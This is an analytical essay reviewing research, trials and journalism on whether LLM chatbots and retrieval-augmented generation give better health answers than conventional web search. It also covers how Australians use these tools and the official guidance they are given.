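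In September 2025, Zuccon gave a talk called "Do LLMs Search Differently?" at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues, includes the abstract. He credited RAG with state-of-the-art results on tasks that need a lot of knowledge and better attribution of answers to sources. But he said that retrieval in RAG "still relies on methods optimised for humans rather than for generators", meaning the LLMs that write the answers. People read results from the top and stop when they have what they need, so search engines put the most relevant page first. According to Zuccon, studies have found that lists in this order can impair LLMs, and that a model may do better when irrelevant documents come first.

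This is a more specific version of his 2024 complaint that the link between search and LLMs is poorly understood. It can't explain the 2023 results, because ChatGPT was given only one page at a time, so the order of pages couldn't have mattered. The abstract also covers relevance but not truth, which matters more for health advice. A page that wrongly recommends ice for burns is still highly relevant to someone asking whether to put ice on a burn.

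Zuccon's working group of eight researchers at the seminar wrote that a search component may return pages that mislead the LLM, and that when an answer is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the search component or the LLM caused the error. They wanted future systems to track where their uncertainty comes from and show it to users.

Trippas, Culpepper and colleagues (2025) had raised similar problems in *Report from the 4th Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne*, after a February 2025 meeting of about 60 researchers, including Zuccon and Koopman. They listed "unclear interactions between internal knowledge and retrieved content" as a major challenge for RAG. They also noted that a traditional search engine ranks its answers by decreasing certainty, while LLM systems usually present one likely answer without indicating how uncertain it is. By that standard, the "Unsure" option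 in the ChatGPT study was an improvement.

### Do search results make the answers better?

In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested search engines, LLMs and the two together. They used 150 questions from the TREC Health Misinformation Track, 50 each from 2020, 2021 and 2022. The 2020 questions are all about COVID-19.

The researchers sent each question to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, kept the top 20 results, and used GPT-3 to classify each page as answering Yes, No or neither. Only 50% to 70% of the results gave the right answer, mostly because many gave no answer. Of those that answered, 80% to 90% were right. The team also simulated a "lazy" searcher, who believes the first answer, and a "diligent" one, who takes a majority vote of three. The lazy searcher did at least as well as the diligent one, while looking at about two results instead of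 about five. Real people may not read a page as accurately as GPT-3 does, so both simulations probably overstate how often people would get the right answer by searching.

The LLMs answered about 80% of the questions correctly without search results, generally better than either simulated searcher. But the wording of the prompt mattered. On the 2022 questions, ChatGPT scored 76% when given only the question and 90% when the prompt steered it towards reputable sources, which few members of the public would think to do.

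The researchers then gave five LLMs passages from Google's top five results. Four of the five did worse on the COVID-19 questions, but the models tended to improve on the other two sets, and the weakest model improved most. With the more careful prompt, text-davinci-002, a predecessor of ChatGPT, went from 36% to more than 70% on the 2021 questions.

Fernández-Pichel and his co-authors called these results promising but inconclusive, which seems right. Five models, five passages, three question sets and two prompts make about 150 comparisons. They list seven as statistically significant, roughly what chance would produce. Their list omits the improvement by text-davinci-002, which gave at least 17 more correct answers out of 50, too many to be luck.

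ChatGPT's improvement on the 2021 questions when given Google's top passage was one of the seven. Luck may have played some part, but the result is the opposite of the fall to 63% that Koopman and Zuccon reported using questions from the same year. The most likely reason is that Koopman and Zuccon supplied whole pages, whether right or wrong, while Fernández-Pichel's team supplied short extracts from pages that Google ranked highly.

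In another experiment, the researchers gave the models three passages and counted how many of the passages were correct. The models hardly ever failed when all three were correct, but accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions. Wrong pages also lowered accuracy in the later tests on GPT-4.1.

Search results may therefore help least when an LLM is wrong, which is when people need them most. On the questions that every LLM got wrong, 4% to 23% of the search engines' top ten results were right, compared with 50% to 60% across all questions. If an LLM wrongly answers that evening primrose oil treats eczema, a search will probably return many web pages that make the same claim.

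All of these models are now old. Newer ones contain more knowledge, so they may need search results less for settled questions like these, though they would still need them for anything that changed after their training.

### Trials with people

*Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025) compared Google with Microsoft Copilot, which combines an LLM with web search. The trial randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland to one or the other between November 2024 and January 2025. Their eight tasks were about finding services and payments rather than getting medical advice. One task was to work out whether a man who uses a wheelchair could get a mobility allowance.

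The Copilot group averaged 68.2% and the Google group 65.9%. Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks. 84% of them named the right service for aged care applications, compared with 58% of Google users, and they listed on average 4.67 of the six criteria for the mobility allowance, compared with 3.43. There was no clear difference on the other six tasks, though 79% of the Google group found a correct phone number for the allowance, compared with 64% of the Copilot group.

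The scoring probably helped Copilot. The assessors gave points for correct information and deducted none for errors, which rewards long answers, and the typical answer from a Copilot user was more than twice as long as one from the search group. Google had also launched AI Overviews in Australia the month before the trial began, so some people in the "conventional" search group may have been reading AI summaries too, which would make the comparison less clean.

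Participants were more willing to adopt Google and thought it took less effort to learn. Koopman's preliminary results in 2024 had suggested that people would rather ask a chatbot. Familiarity with Google could explain the difference.

A larger University of Oxford trial was closer to Zuccon's original concern, people trying to work out what is wrong with them. It involved 1,298 people in the UK, according to *AI chatbots are worse than search engines for medical advice* (2026). Some used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R) to assess symptoms and decide what to do, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or their own knowledge. The LLMs did well at the task by themselves, but people using them were no better than the control group at judging urgency and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

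I think this is the most important result of the period because it concerns what people conclude rather than what the software can answer. The models were about two years old when the results made the news, and better ones may have narrowed the gap. But these models could already answer correctly on their own, and the problem arose when people used them. A more accurate model won't necessarily fix that.

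Some of the coverage again overstated the trial's findings. The control group could use anything, so the trial doesn't show that chatbots are worse than search engines in particular. Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates the global health network HIFA, pointed out in a post titled *BBC: Using AI for medical advice 'dangerous', study finds* that the word "dangerous" does not appear in the paper.

### Errors in AI summaries and chatbots

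Journalists have supplied much of the evidence about AI summaries in search. In January 2026 the Guardian found inaccurate health information in Google's AI Overviews. Sify, a technology site, reported that one summary about liver function tests could have led people with serious liver disease to think they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for some searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests".

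The following month, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accused Google of playing down warnings that its medical summaries may be wrong. The company says AI Overviews include advice on when to consult an expert or check the information. These reports show that bad summaries reached the public, but an investigation that looks for errors can't measure how common they are.

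The same caution applies to The Conversation's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), which describes a "stress test" of five popular chatbots. It opens with a question about which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer, and a good answer would have to challenge that question. If many of the questions were like that, the chatbots may do considerably better on ordinary ones. The article also reports footnotes that lead nowhere, a serious fault in any system that is supposed to let readers check its sources.

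### Replace or combine?

The argument about replacing web search is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Metzler and colleagues proposed that LLMs could answer people directly instead of sending them to sources. Shah and Bender replied the next year that such a system was neither feasible nor desirable, according to Google Research's *Generative Information Retrieval*, a summary of a keynote talk. Companies have since built such systems, so the dispute is now mostly about whether they are desirable.

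Replacing web search with AI can mean two things. An LLM might answer from its training alone, without a search engine, or a search engine might keep working in the background while a written answer replaces the list of links on the screen. Mark Sanderson, a professor of information retrieval at RMIT University in Melbourne, was talking about the second in May 2026. Asked whether search was dead, he said in RMIT's *Is the Google search dead?*, "No, but it now plays a partnership role with AI." He explained that an AI tool often turns a question into several web searches and bases its answer on what they find. He thinks the need to know the right keyword is dying out.

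That would help with queries like "yellow eyes", which Zuccon studied in 2015. It would help less with the problem he raised in 2024, because he said the partnership itself was poorly understood.

The Dagstuhl organisers asked participants beforehand whether RAG would replace ranked search for end users. Hagen and colleagues report 16 votes for No and 13 for Yes. They did not name the voters, so Zuccon's view is unknown. The two sides disagreed less than the count suggests, as one voter on each side wrote that the change was already happening in web search but that ranked lists would remain for uses such as finding a particular website or product.

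The best argument for a written answer is that it does work most people won't do. A Dagstuhl working group judged RAG better than a ranked list when someone needs to combine information from many sources. Several Yes voters also expected that few people would check the pages behind an answer. That prediction is plausible, but it is a poor reason to want the change for health advice, where the pages may be wrong.

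Those who want to keep the list of search results argue that people should be able to choose which sources to trust. One No voter thought RAG could replace search for questions with an answer, but not for decisions. Health questions often involve both. For example, "Will drinking vinegar dissolve a stuck fish bone?" has a one-word answer, but the person asking is also about to decide whether to drink vinegar. Another voter objected that a few companies would control what everyone reads.

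A different Dagstuhl group proposed reversing RAG into "generation-augmented retrieval", where an LLM improves the list of pages instead of replacing it, for example by writing better summaries or fact-checking the documents. This seems the most promising version for health advice because people can still see the sources and the LLM directly addresses pages with wrong information. But it depends on whether the LLM can recognise those pages and whether people are willing to read a list.

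*Dr Google vs Dr ChatGPT in online health self consultation*, a 2026 review in the journal Informatics, describes a similar trade-off. Google makes sources easier to trace and verify, but the information is fragmented and people see more commercial content. The review recommends "hybrid human–AI models" with professionals involved, which differs from combining a search engine with an LLM.

### Current use and advice in Australia

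Nearly one in ten Australians said they had asked ChatGPT a health question in the first half of 2024, according to figures cited by Simmich. That was before AI Overviews arrived, so the share who now get health information from an LLM, intentionally or not, is probably much higher. ABC News' *Can AI Chatbots Provide Accurate, Tailored Medical Advice?* (2026) reported that around 230 million people turn to ChatGPT for medical advice, a figure that covers far more than Australia. In January, Australians could join a waiting list for ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions. OpenAI says it is for information, not diagnosis or treatment.

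Convenience is part of the reason people ask chatbots about health. Shortfalls in health care also appear to contribute, according to an assessment of health queries to one chatbot reported in Nature's *People are turning to AI chatbots to plug gaps in health information* (2026).

Australian advice to the public now assumes that people will use these tools. In RMIT University's *Should you trust Google's AI Overview?* (2025), Oleg Zendel, who studies LLMs and search there, said that AI Overviews were great for quick, everyday questions, but that for health questions people should check an official website or speak to a professional. He also worried that AI Overviews make searchers more passive.

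Healthdirect, whose symptom checker Zuccon's team copied for the 2021 study, goes further in *Using AI to better understand health information* and suggests five questions to ask a chatbot. One is a request to explain a medical term or test result in simple language, which is low-risk. In another, people describe their symptoms and ask for possible reasons. Healthdirect tells them not to use AI for diagnosis or emergencies, but someone who has just read a list of possible causes may not notice how that differs from a diagnosis. In 2015 Zuccon advised against using search engines for much the same purpose.

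Healthdirect also suggests that people give their age and gender when asking about a condition. This is more sensible than the advice to "keep it simple" in the 2024 coverage. But it means telling a technology company more about your health, so Healthdirect includes tips on protecting privacy.
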